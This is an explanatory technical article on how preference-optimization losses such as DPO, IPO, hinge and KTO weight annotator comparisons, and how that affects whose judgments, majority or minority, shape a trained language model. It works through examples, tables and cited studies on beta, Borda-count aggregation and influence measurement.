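# How preference losses weight comparisons, and whose judgments that favours

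## Preference pairs and the weight a loss gives them

Preference optimization trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Developers also use it on image and speech models. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after further training on examples of good answers. Comparisons became popular partly because they are often easier to collect than demonstrations by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

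Some comparisons affect the model more than others during training. How much each one does depends on the loss function, a formula for how badly the model currently fits the comparisons, which training adjusts the model to reduce. Since the comparisons come from people, a loss that gives some comparisons more weight will often give some people's judgments more weight, whether or not anyone intended this.

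### From a comparison to a loss

To make a preference pair, a developer takes a prompt, has a model generate two responses, and shows both to an annotator, who picks one. The standard training record contains the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the one picked, but not how strongly the annotator preferred it or who the annotator was. One widely used collection, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations with a human, each ending in two candidate replies and a label.

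To learn from such labels one needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

Pr(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The score depends only on the response, and the formula has no term for the person judging, so it can represent consistent disagreement between two annotators only as chance variation.

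The older way of using this model has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labels, and then use reinforcement learning to move the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) towards responses with high scores. A penalty holds the policy near the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training, and a setting called beta fixes the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to do this in one stage. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any scores r, the policy that best trades score against penalty is

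p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where p(y) is the policy's probability for response y, q(y) is the reference policy's, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = beta · log(p(y) / q(y)) + beta · log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. With A as the response that the annotator preferred, what remains is the margin:

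z = beta · [log(p(A) / q(A)) − log(p(B) / q(B))]

The policy's implied probability for the annotator's label is then sigmoid(z), and the DPO loss for the pair is −log sigmoid(z). DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, because it computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities.

The margin measures how far the policy has moved since preference training began, not which response is now more likely under the policy. Because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, every pair starts at z = 0, even if the rejected response was a thousand times more probable than the preferred one. A negative margin means that training has so far shifted the odds against the label. When researchers say a model ranks a pair wrongly, they mean its ranking by this implicit score.

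The size of z also means little without beta. At the default of 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, z = 2 means that the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, nearly 500 million. At the 0.5 they used for summarization, the factor is about 55. (The probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of word fragments, so the larger figure is less wild than it looks.)

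### The slope of the loss

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which shifts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Write the loss for one pair as f(z). By the chain rule, the pair contributes to the step

−f′(z) × (gradient of z)

The gradient of z is the direction in parameter space that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The number multiplying this gradient, called the pair weight, is minus the slope of the loss at the pair's current margin.

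For DPO, the pair weight is sigmoid(−z), because the slope of log sigmoid(z) is 1 − sigmoid(z), which equals sigmoid(−z). This weight is the probability that the current policy implies for the label the annotator did not give. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback, describes it as "how wrong" the model is, which is fair if "wrong" means "at odds with this label". The formula gives a careless click and a sincere minority judgment the same weight if their margins are the same.

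DPO starts by weighting everyone's comparisons equally, because at the first step all margins are zero and so all weights are 0.5. The weights become unequal as the policy fits some labels before others. This doesn't happen in ordinary training on example answers. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), which presents a model that handles both text and images, derives the updates for several methods side by side and shows that this kind of training gives each example answer a constant weight of 1.

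Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several existing methods, including DPO, differ only in the function f that they apply to the margin. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC uses the hinge loss, and IPO uses a squared loss. The table uses the formulas from *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) to show the weight each loss gives at three margins.

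| Loss | f(z) | Pair weight | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(−z) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1/2)² | 1 − 2z | 5 | 1 | −3 |

Under the logistic loss, a pair that the policy has moved against counts about seven times as much as a pair it has already learned. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a learned pair continues to have a small influence throughout training. The weight cannot exceed 1, which is twice its starting value, however badly the policy fits the label.

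The hinge loss gives full weight to every pair with a margin below 1, however far below, and no weight to pairs with a margin above 1. Annotators whose judgments the model learns quickly therefore stop influencing its updates, unless later training pushes the margins of their pairs back below 1.

The squared loss sets no upper limit on a pair's weight, and the weight turns negative past z = 1/2. When the weight is negative, as at z = 2, a training step on the pair makes the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one. This is deliberate, because the loss is meant to move each pair toward a target margin, whether the pair is above or below it. The target is partly a convention. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (z − 1)², which would change the bottom row to 6, 2 and −2 and make the weight turn negative past z = 1.

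The figures can be compared along a row but not down a column, because multiplying a whole loss by a constant changes every weight in it without favouring anyone's judgments. How steeply the weight changes with the margin does matter, and it varies widely across the family. The exponential loss, which Tang and colleagues list as an untried option, would give weights of 7.4, 1 and 0.14.

These differences matter little in practice if judged by average quality. Tang and colleagues trained summarizers with the various losses and found similar peak performance once beta suited the loss. But an average win rate does not show whose labels produced it, so two losses could have the same win rate and still have drawn on different annotators.

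### Why DPO kept its weight

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model could degenerate without the weighting coefficient. They kept the weight for that reason, which had nothing to do with annotators. Their evidence was a baseline called unlikelihood training, which simply raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On prompts asking for a summary of a Reddit post, it repeatedly produced the word "when". Because of this failure, which they attributed to unconstrained minimization of likelihood, they left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons.

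That diagnosis fits the algebra. When the raising and the lowering have equal strength, unlikelihood training amounts to a loss with a constant slope, so a pair keeps its full weight however far apart its responses already are. Training can keep pushing the probability of a rejected response towards zero, and the model's general command of language deteriorates as it does. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a weight that shrinks, falls to zero or changes sign once a pair is well separated. It doesn't favour the particular curve sigmoid(−z), since the hinge and squared losses also stop pushing well-separated pairs further apart, and it doesn't show whether a pair at z = −2 should count for more than a pair at zero.

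### What the weight leaves out

How much a pair changes the model depends partly on its weight and partly on how often the pair, or one like it, occurs. The weight applies to each occurrence, so an annotator with twice as many pairs has twice as many terms in the sum. The number of pairs can simply result from how someone built the dataset. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four completions for each opening and formed all six possible pairs, so each completion appeared in three comparisons. A sentiment classifier took the annotator's place.

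How much a pair changes the model also depends on the size of the gradient that its weight multiplies. For DPO, the gradient of z is beta times the difference between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If the two responses are almost the same text, these gradients nearly cancel, so even a pair at full weight barely changes the model.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put these factors into one formula. Over a single small step of DPO, the change in a response's score is approximately

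2 × step size × (true win rate − implied win rate) × frequency × (gradient)²

The bracketed gap does for a whole response what the pair weight does for a pair. It is the rate at which annotators prefer the response to the alternatives, minus the rate the current policy implies. A response that never occurs in the data has a frequency of zero, so the formula gives it no update, however good it is.

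The formula treats each response's probability as if it changed independently, but training on one response also affects others. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as intended. A third response, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also gained probability. When they trained on many pairs at once, these side effects accumulated, and many of the preferred responses became less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that, with DPO in speech models, a margin can widen while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more.

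The same study describes a variant, weighted preference optimization, that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a non-negative factor. DPO already weights each pair by sigmoid(−z), so a developer who sets this factor adjusts the existing weight, and the pair's new weight is the product of the two.

Influence is how much the final policy would differ if a judgment, or a group's judgments, had been absent or altered. Unlike weight, which applies to a single training step, influence depends on all the steps, because other pairs can repeat, dilute or undo one pair's effect.

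### Measuring influence

The simplest measure is a group's share of the total weight. Suppose that 100 pairs come from nurses and 100 from lawyers. Partway through DPO training, 90 of the nurses' pairs have z = 2 and 10 have z = −2, while the lawyers' pairs are split evenly between the two values. The nurses' weights sum to about 19.5 and the lawyers' to 50, so the lawyers have 72% of the weight, though each group had half at the first step. Under the hinge loss the lawyers' share would be 83%. Under the squared loss the sums are −220 for the nurses and 100 for the lawyers, so a percentage would be meaningless, and one would have to report the pulls towards the labels and away from them separately.

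The lawyers' weight is high because the policy has not learned half of their labels, so a high weight does not show that the policy is adopting their preferences. If those labels contradict the nurses' on similar prompts, the lawyers' large share of the weight suggests that the policy has so far learned the nurses' labels instead. That share does not determine which labels the policy will eventually fit. The lawyers' heavily weighted pairs may also push the policy in different directions and cancel out.

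A direct way to measure how a group's pairs affect a model is to remove them, retrain from the same starting point, and compare the two models on a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a held-out set of comparisons. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining as the standard for checking methods that need less computation. The drawback is that every group needs its own training run.

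Influence functions estimate the result without the second run. Starting from the finished model, they calculate how its parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly more or less, and how that shift would change the chosen quantity. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. The effects of groups of examples are harder to estimate. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that estimated and actual effects correlated well across many datasets, even where the errors were large, but that theory does not guarantee this correlation. The estimates are therefore better for ranking groups than for measuring the size of their effects.

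The usual estimate of a group's influence on a model adds up its members' individual influences. Heo and colleagues show that this sum is inaccurate when examples resemble one another. If forty annotators share a view, removing any one of them changes little, because the other thirty-nine still express it. Removing all forty may remove the view from the model, and adding up forty small effects would then understate the group's influence. Heo and colleagues correct the estimate by adding a term for how far any two examples push the model in the same direction. The corrected estimate matched the results of actual retraining much more closely, though the tests used small classifiers, not preference-trained language models.

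*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for DPO in which a pair's estimated influence is its weight multiplied by how well its gradient lines up with the average gradient of a validation set, a separate batch of comparisons that stands in for what the model ought to learn. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, influence rose with the margin (a correlation of 0.67), and so tended to be higher where the weight was lower. Influence can also be negative, and a heavy pair that pulls against the validation set scores far below zero. Heavy pairs therefore tended to help less, though they may still have moved the model a great deal. Even at that model size, the computation took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs.

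Every such score depends on the validation set, which somebody has to choose. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use this dependence to find labels that favour long answers for their length, by validating against comparisons in which the concise answer won. They also applied the method to the original Anthropic labels and had people check 100 that it flagged as harmful. The checkers judged 47 to be mislabelled. The other 53 conflicted with the validation set, but the checkers did not consider them mistakes.

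## Ordinary DPO when annotators are divided

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses to one prompt. Seventy prefer A, thirty prefer B, and none of them mislabels their preference. If z is the margin of A over B, the majority's pairs have margin z and the minority's have margin −z, so any training step that fits one group better fits the other worse.

### Where training stops

At the first step every pair weighs 0.5. The majority's pairs pull towards A with a total weight of 35 and the minority's pull towards B with 15, so z rises. As it rises, the majority's weights, sigmoid(−z), shrink and the minority's, sigmoid(z), grow. The pulls cancel when

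0.7 × sigmoid(−z) = 0.3 × sigmoid(z)

Since sigmoid(z) divided by sigmoid(−z) is e^z, this happens at z = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each minority pair then has a weight of 0.7 and each majority pair a weight of 0.3, so each group's total weight is 21. The policy's implied probability that an annotator prefers A is sigmoid(0.85), or 70%, which matches the true share of annotators who prefer A.

The minority, 30% of the annotators, holds half of the total weight, so one of its judgments counts 2.3 times as much as one of the majority's. This extra weight only stops the policy from moving further against the minority.

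### How beta turns a split into near-unanimity

The resting margin is the same for every beta, but the odds that go with it are not. Dividing z by beta and taking the exponential gives

p(A)/p(B) = q(A)/q(B) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/beta)

With beta = 0.1, the last factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. If the reference policy was equally likely to give either response, the trained policy gives B about once in 4,800 responses. Minimising the loss recovers the annotators' split correctly, but the resulting policy almost never gives the response that 30% of them preferred.

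*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the policy would give the response the majority prefers if there were only two possible responses and the reference policy favoured neither.

| beta | 51/49 split | 70/30 split | 80/20 split |
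|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

This happens because a small beta weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Little then stops the policy from giving the highest-scoring response nearly every time, however narrow its lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the limiting case, in which there is no penalty and the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%.

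Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to a single setting that controls both how close the policy stays to the reference policy and how varied its answers are, so they give each its own setting. When the one for variety equals 1 and the reference policy is evenly split, their method gives A 70% of the time. In their experiments, the best results came from values between those for ordinary DPO and full proportionality, because quality fell as the answers became more varied. One explanation they offer is label noise. If people disagree because some clicked carelessly, sharpening the split works like a majority vote and removes the errors.

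Giving the majority answer almost every time can be defended even when every label is sincere. If users split 70/30 between A and B, as the annotators do, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. One that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The defence is weaker if the same people are in the minority on prompt after prompt, since they then rarely get the answer they prefer. It is also weaker where users want to see the range of opinion rather than a single answer, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality.

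### Other losses on the same split

Other losses have different balance points. For any of them, the majority and minority pulls balance when a minority pair weighs 7/3 times as much as a majority pair, so the balance point depends on how quickly the weight of a misranked pair outgrows that of a correctly ranked one. The table adds a loss equal to sigmoid(−z), without the logarithm that DPO applies.

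| Loss | Minority pair's weight ÷ majority pair's weight | Resting z | Change in the odds of A at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, (z − 1/2)² | (1 + 2z) / (1 − 2z) | 0.2 | × 7.4 |
| Exponential | e^(2z) | 0.42 | × 69 |
| Logistic (DPO) | e^z | 0.85 | × 4,800 |
| Hinge | 1 until z = 1, then unlimited | 1 | × 22,000 |
| Sigmoid | 1 at every margin | none | grows without limit |

Under the first three losses a pair gains weight as the policy moves against it, so the minority's pull eventually matches the majority's. The sigmoid loss works differently. Its pair weight is sigmoid(z) × sigmoid(−z), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.10 at both 2 and −2. A badly misranked pair therefore loses weight as fast as a well-learned one, the majority out-pulls the minority by 7 to 3 at every margin, and z keeps rising for as long as training lasts. (Corrections for label noise move the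 resting point too, in a direction that depends on the correction.)

Under the hinge loss, a misranked pair has the same full weight however badly it is misranked. The majority outweighs the minority until z = 1, where the majority's pairs drop out. A 51% majority or a unanimous group would reach the same point, since nothing pushes the margin past 1. The thirty minority pairs in this example therefore have full weight at every step but no influence on where training ends. Under DPO they do affect the result, since without them z would grow without limit, but at beta = 0.1 a reader of the model's answers would hardly notice the effect.

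The last column needs care because developers can choose a different beta for each loss. The exponential loss at beta = 0.05 yields exactly the same policy as DPO at 0.1, so its lower resting point reflects only a difference of scale. The squared loss differs by more than scale, because its margin reaches only 0.5 even when annotators are unanimous, whereas DPO's margin grows without limit as a majority approaches 100%. At beta = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 150.

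### When DPO gives the minority's answer

The formula for the odds also contains the reference policy's own odds, and these can outweigh the majority. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, state the condition as their Theorem 4.3. For the 70/30 split, the optimal DPO policy gives B more probability than A whenever

0.7^(1/beta) × q(A) < 0.3^(1/beta) × q(B)

At beta = 0.1 this requires a reference policy that favours B by more than 4,800 to one, and at beta = 0.5 by only 5.4 to one. A larger beta preserves more of the minority's share when the reference policy is even, but it also makes it easier for a lopsided reference policy to outweigh the majority.

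Odds of 4,800 to one between two whole responses are not unusual. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that the difference in length is the cause. If each word fragment has a probability of one half on average, thirteen extra fragments make a response about 8,000 times less likely. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives an example in which an untuned Mistral model gave one of four candidate responses about three million times the probability of the next.

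Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, provide figures for estimating how often the condition holds. They used the reference policies of published models and the AlpacaFarm comparisons to calculate how often a perfectly trained policy would give the majority's response more probability than the other. For two DPO-trained models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, it would do so in 99% of pairs at the median beta they tried and about 90% at the worst. The theorem's case would therefore typically arise in about one pair in a hundred. But the actual models favoured the majority's response in only 42% of pairs, or a little over half after an adjustment for length. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the order in which the reference policy ranks two responses. In practice, then, the reference policy's ranking prevails over the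 majority's far more often than the theorem implies.

KTO, the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose instead, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. To apply it to pairs, they mark the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable, so A receives 70 desirable marks and 30 undesirable ones. Let u be beta times the gain in a response's log-probability since training began, measured from a baseline that all responses share. A desirable mark adds sigmoid(−u) to the loss, and an undesirable mark adds sigmoid(u). Both kinds of mark have the same weight, sigmoid(u) × sigmoid(−u), whatever the value of u. The 30 undesirable marks on A therefore cancel 30 of the desirable ones, and the remaining 40 push A up. Similarly, B is left with 40 undesirable marks, which push it down. KTO therefore pushes towards the majority's choice at every step, for the same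 reason as the sigmoid loss.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory. They add that a response's contribution vanishes as u becomes very large or very negative, which may keep the model from fitting mislabelled examples. They concede that this may also keep it from learning examples that are hard but necessary.

The first conclusion is doubtful because the theorem compares where DPO ends with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards A at first, and the theorem does not show that KTO training lasts long enough to overturn a reference policy that favours B by a million to one. In the paper's human evaluation, KTO's answers won 73% of comparisons with a fixed set of target answers and DPO's won 62%, but these averages cannot show that contradictory labels caused the difference.

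More fundamentally, calling the minority's answer the worst case assumes that the majority is right. That is reasonable if the thirty labels are mistakes, but if they are sincere, it assumes the very point in dispute. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that settling contradictions in the majority's favour "does not comport with many theories of fairness". They mention John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them.

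B wins because the model already favoured it, perhaps only because it was shorter, so it would be just as wrong to credit DPO with protecting minorities here. If the reference policy had leaned towards A, the response those thirty people preferred would have ended up with even less probability than it gets when the reference policy favours neither.

The reference policy also affects how much a single judgment matters. If it favours B by just enough to cancel the majority, the trained policy gives each response half the time, and one more annotator who prefers B raises B's share from 50% to 58%. With an even reference policy, the same annotator raises B's share from 0.021% to 0.029%. Holliday and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity on 1,399 prompts from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people rank four responses to each prompt. They changed or removed one person's ranking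 at a time. This shifted a response's probability by at least one percentage point in 13 to 332 of the prompts, depending on the training method and its settings.

### Majority and minority margins in trained models

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B with DPO and observed what happened to the two groups' margins. They used data from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions on world affairs with answers broken down by country. They took 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 rephrase each one as small talk and write a reply for every answer option.

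Yao and colleagues built these pairs from survey answers, without annotators comparing the replies. For each pair, they drew the opinion in the preferred reply in proportion to its share of the country's survey answers, and picked the opinion in the rejected reply at random from the other options. They made two sets of American data, with 14,321 and 176,905 training pairs, to suit the two models. They first trained both models on example replies, then ran 20 passes of DPO with beta at 0.1.

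During DPO training, the margin rose on test pairs whose preferred reply expressed the most common opinion. On pairs whose preferred reply expressed the least common opinion, the margin was negative and kept falling in both models. The models' stated opinions also drifted away from the survey responses. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' distribution of opinions and the survey's, where zero means the two are identical.

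| Country | GPT-2 Large before DPO | GPT-2 Large after DPO | Pythia-2.8B before DPO | Pythia-2.8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.122 | 0.352 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 0.328 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.137 | 0.386 |

Yao and colleagues attribute this to interference between contradictory pairs, which offset each other, impairing DPO and skewing it towards the majority. The 70/30 calculation suggests a simpler reading, that DPO is working as designed. In that calculation, the minority's margin also starts at zero and falls to −0.85. Yao and colleagues built their pairs in a way that produces the same effect on every question. Among the pairs that compare two opinions, each opinion wins in proportion to its survey share, so one opinion's margin over the other settles at the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the other's. The least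 common opinion's margin therefore never settles above zero.

On one of their questions, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of the answers were "somewhat good job" and 24% were "somewhat bad job". This is the same 7 to 3 ratio as in the running example, so exact training would multiply the odds between the two answers by 4,800. DPO gives minority pairs more weight as their margins fall, so the falling margins do not show that it gives them too little. The margins fell despite the added weight, which shows that in real networks a rising weight does not preserve a minority's share of the answers.

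As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose group distributional preference optimization, which trains the model to state each opinion as often as the survey respondents did and then to write a reply that fits it. Because each comparison comes with a stated opinion, the pairs no longer contradict one another. Margins rose for both majority and minority pairs, and the distance on the American questions fell to 0.188 for GPT-2 Large and 0.068 for Pythia. The method requires knowing which opinion lies behind each label, and Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, object that it depends heavily on sorting people's beliefs accurately.

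### Why a trained network can depart from the calculation

When Holliday and colleagues trained Qwen and Mistral models with DPO on rankings from CoVal, the resulting probabilities closely matched the two-response formula's extension to four responses. But the formula assumes that training can set each response's probability freely and continues until the pulls balance. Ordinary training on thousands of prompts may meet neither condition.

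Some of the probability can go to responses outside the pair. Yao and colleagues' DPO-trained GPT-2 answered a survey question about the European Union and climate change with "about right", which was not one of that question's options.

The path that training takes can also affect the result. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that two DPO runs that reached the same final beta by different paths produced measurably different margins on the same test questions. The path would have made no difference if both runs had reached a single best policy.

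A network also uses the same parameters for every response, so it may not be able to represent the ideal margins for all of them at once. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats how closely a policy's available scores can approach the ideal log-odds as the central question about DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the second-best response more likely and the best one less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ranked the best response first, with a probability of 48%. With fifty comparisons between the second-best and the worst, and five of each other pair, it ranked the best response last, at 21%. Annotators' opinions of the best response had not changed, but the fifty comparisons raised the probability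 of the second-best response, and the shared parameter lowered that of the best one.

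## Pooling rankings over several responses

With only two responses, the logistic, squared, hinge and sigmoid losses all push the policy towards the response that more annotators prefer. With three or more, different losses can rank different responses first. Training gives each response a single score, and often no set of scores fits people's comparisons exactly, so the loss determines which comparisons the policy will get wrong. Social choice theorists study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and they call a procedure for doing this a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

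Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. The table shows how often a fully trained policy would give each response at beta = 0.1, if the reference policy favours none of them and training can set each probability freely.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.01% |
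| Squared, (z − 1/2)² | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Hinge | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |
| Sigmoid | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 0% |

A majority of annotators put A first, yet DPO gives B almost every time.

### Why DPO follows the Borda count

The Borda count gives a response one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. In the example, A earns 120 points, B earns 140 and C earns 40.

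DPO arrives at the same order because of how it weights pairs. It weights each label for one response over another by one minus the label's implied probability. Summed over all the labels on a pair, the net pull on a response is the number of comparisons times the gap between its actual and implied win rates. Training settles when these pulls sum to zero for every response, so each response's total implied wins equal its total actual wins. A response with a higher score has a higher implied win rate against every rival, so it also has more actual wins and therefore more Borda points.

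In the example, DPO settles on a 42% chance that A beats B and a 78% chance that A beats C. The true rate is 60% for both, so the two errors cancel. The heaviest labels are the minority's judgments that C is better than A, at 0.78 each. Over all three pairs, each of the 40 annotators in the minority has a total weight of 1.38, and each of the 60 in the majority has 0.98. By ranking A below C, the minority helps B, although B is not part of that comparison. A would have come first if the same 40 people had ranked the responses B, A, C.

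Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, state the result for DPO, adapting earlier work on reward models by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. It orders responses by how much training multiplies their probability under the reference policy. It assumes unlimited data, a policy that can give each response any score, and pairs of responses drawn independently from one pool. The Borda count is then the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random draw from that pool. For the final probabilities to follow the Borda order too, Holliday and colleagues require a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, and complete rankings without ties.

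### Mild majorities and strong minorities

The Borda count depends much more on how often people prefer a response than on how strongly they prefer it. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equal-sized groups of readers choosing among summaries of three lengths. Each group chooses according to its own Bradley-Terry scores.

| Readers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
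| Strongly prefer short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Readers who like long summaries choose a long one over a medium one 95% of the time. The other two groups each choose the medium one 73% of the time, so medium summaries win 50.3% of these comparisons overall. They beat short summaries by the same margin, which gives them the highest Borda count even though they have the lowest average score. With beta at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time, while a policy trained on the average scores would produce them less than 2% of the time.

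In Shirali and colleagues' other example, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, scoring it 1 and the alternative 0.5. The other 10% find that response offensive, scoring it −10 and the alternative 0.5. The offensive response has the lower average score, −0.1 against 0.5, but it wins 56% of comparisons. (The Borda counts they give, 0.53 and 0.47, include draws of a response against itself.) At beta = 0.1, a policy trained with DPO would give the offensive response 92% of the time, and one trained on average scores would give it about 0.25% of the time. People in the minority almost always reject it, but each rejection is still one label, and no label can weigh more than 1 under DPO.

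No one can tell from anonymous comparisons that the minority feels so strongly. If everyone instead had the same mild preference of 0.24 points for the first response, it would again win 56% of comparisons. The labels from the two populations would look alike, although their average scores favour different responses. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. This holds for every loss, so reweighting anonymous pairs cannot solve the problem.

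Their argument for using the average starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes none of its choices. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the constant, and a pooled ranking should not depend on it. They prove that if a response's pooled score depends only on the groups' scores for that response, only weighted sums meet this requirement. This excludes, for example, ranking responses by their score in the worst-off group. They then weight all people equally, arguing that unequal weights need strong justification.

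Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't exclude the Borda count, because a response's Borda count also depends on the other responses it is compared with. Averaging people's Bradley-Terry scores has a different problem, because each person's scale depends on how consistently they choose. Someone who chooses carefully will have larger score differences than someone who feels just as strongly but chooses erratically, and will therefore count for more in the average. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine people's scores as a social and policy question.

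If developers know which group gave each label, a loss much like DPO's can recover the average. Suppose three groups of equal size each judge the same pair of responses, A and B. The odds that all three prefer A rather than all three preferring B are the product of the groups' separate odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the groups' score differences, so training only on unanimous pairs recovers the average. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that recovers the average must give zero weight to pairs on which the groups disagree.

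They tried the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B, with simulated labels from three groups that preferred responses of different lengths. The trained model agreed with the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. To obtain unanimous labels, they redrew the simulated choices until all three groups agreed, which developers with a fixed set of human labels cannot do. They suggest that a more practical route is to train a reward model for each group, average the scores, and relabel the pairs accordingly.

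### How often each pair comes up

How often a pair appears also acts as a weight. In the example of the 60 and the 40, A has a higher Borda count than B if C makes up less than 20% of the pool from which developers draw responses, and a lower one if it makes up more. Although nobody ranks C first, each additional appearance of C raises B's count relative to A's, because B wins every comparison with C and A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C.

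To see how common such sensitivity might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, replacing a uniform pool with a different one could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which option came first. In half of the sensitive questions, shifting less than 23% of the pool from some options to others was enough. Respondents had picked one answer from a list rather than comparing options in pairs, so the estimates relied on a model of how people choose.

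The pool makes no difference to DPO if Bradley-Terry scores fit every pair's win rate exactly. Those scores then minimise the loss on each pair, so they also minimise the total, however often each pair appears. Conversely, if DPO reaches the same scores for every pool, those scores must fit every pair's win rate, because in a pool made up almost entirely of two responses they must match that pair's win rate almost perfectly. Mixing groups with different preferences generally makes an exact fit impossible, even if each group follows Bradley-Terry by itself.

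Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this independence fragile and study what happens without it, mainly for the squared loss. Under that loss, a response's score is its average win rate against the pool. They prove that for any number of responses above two, some sets of preferences have a consistent majority order, yet the choice of pool can put the best response in any position except last. If one response beats every other by majority, though, some pool will put it first.

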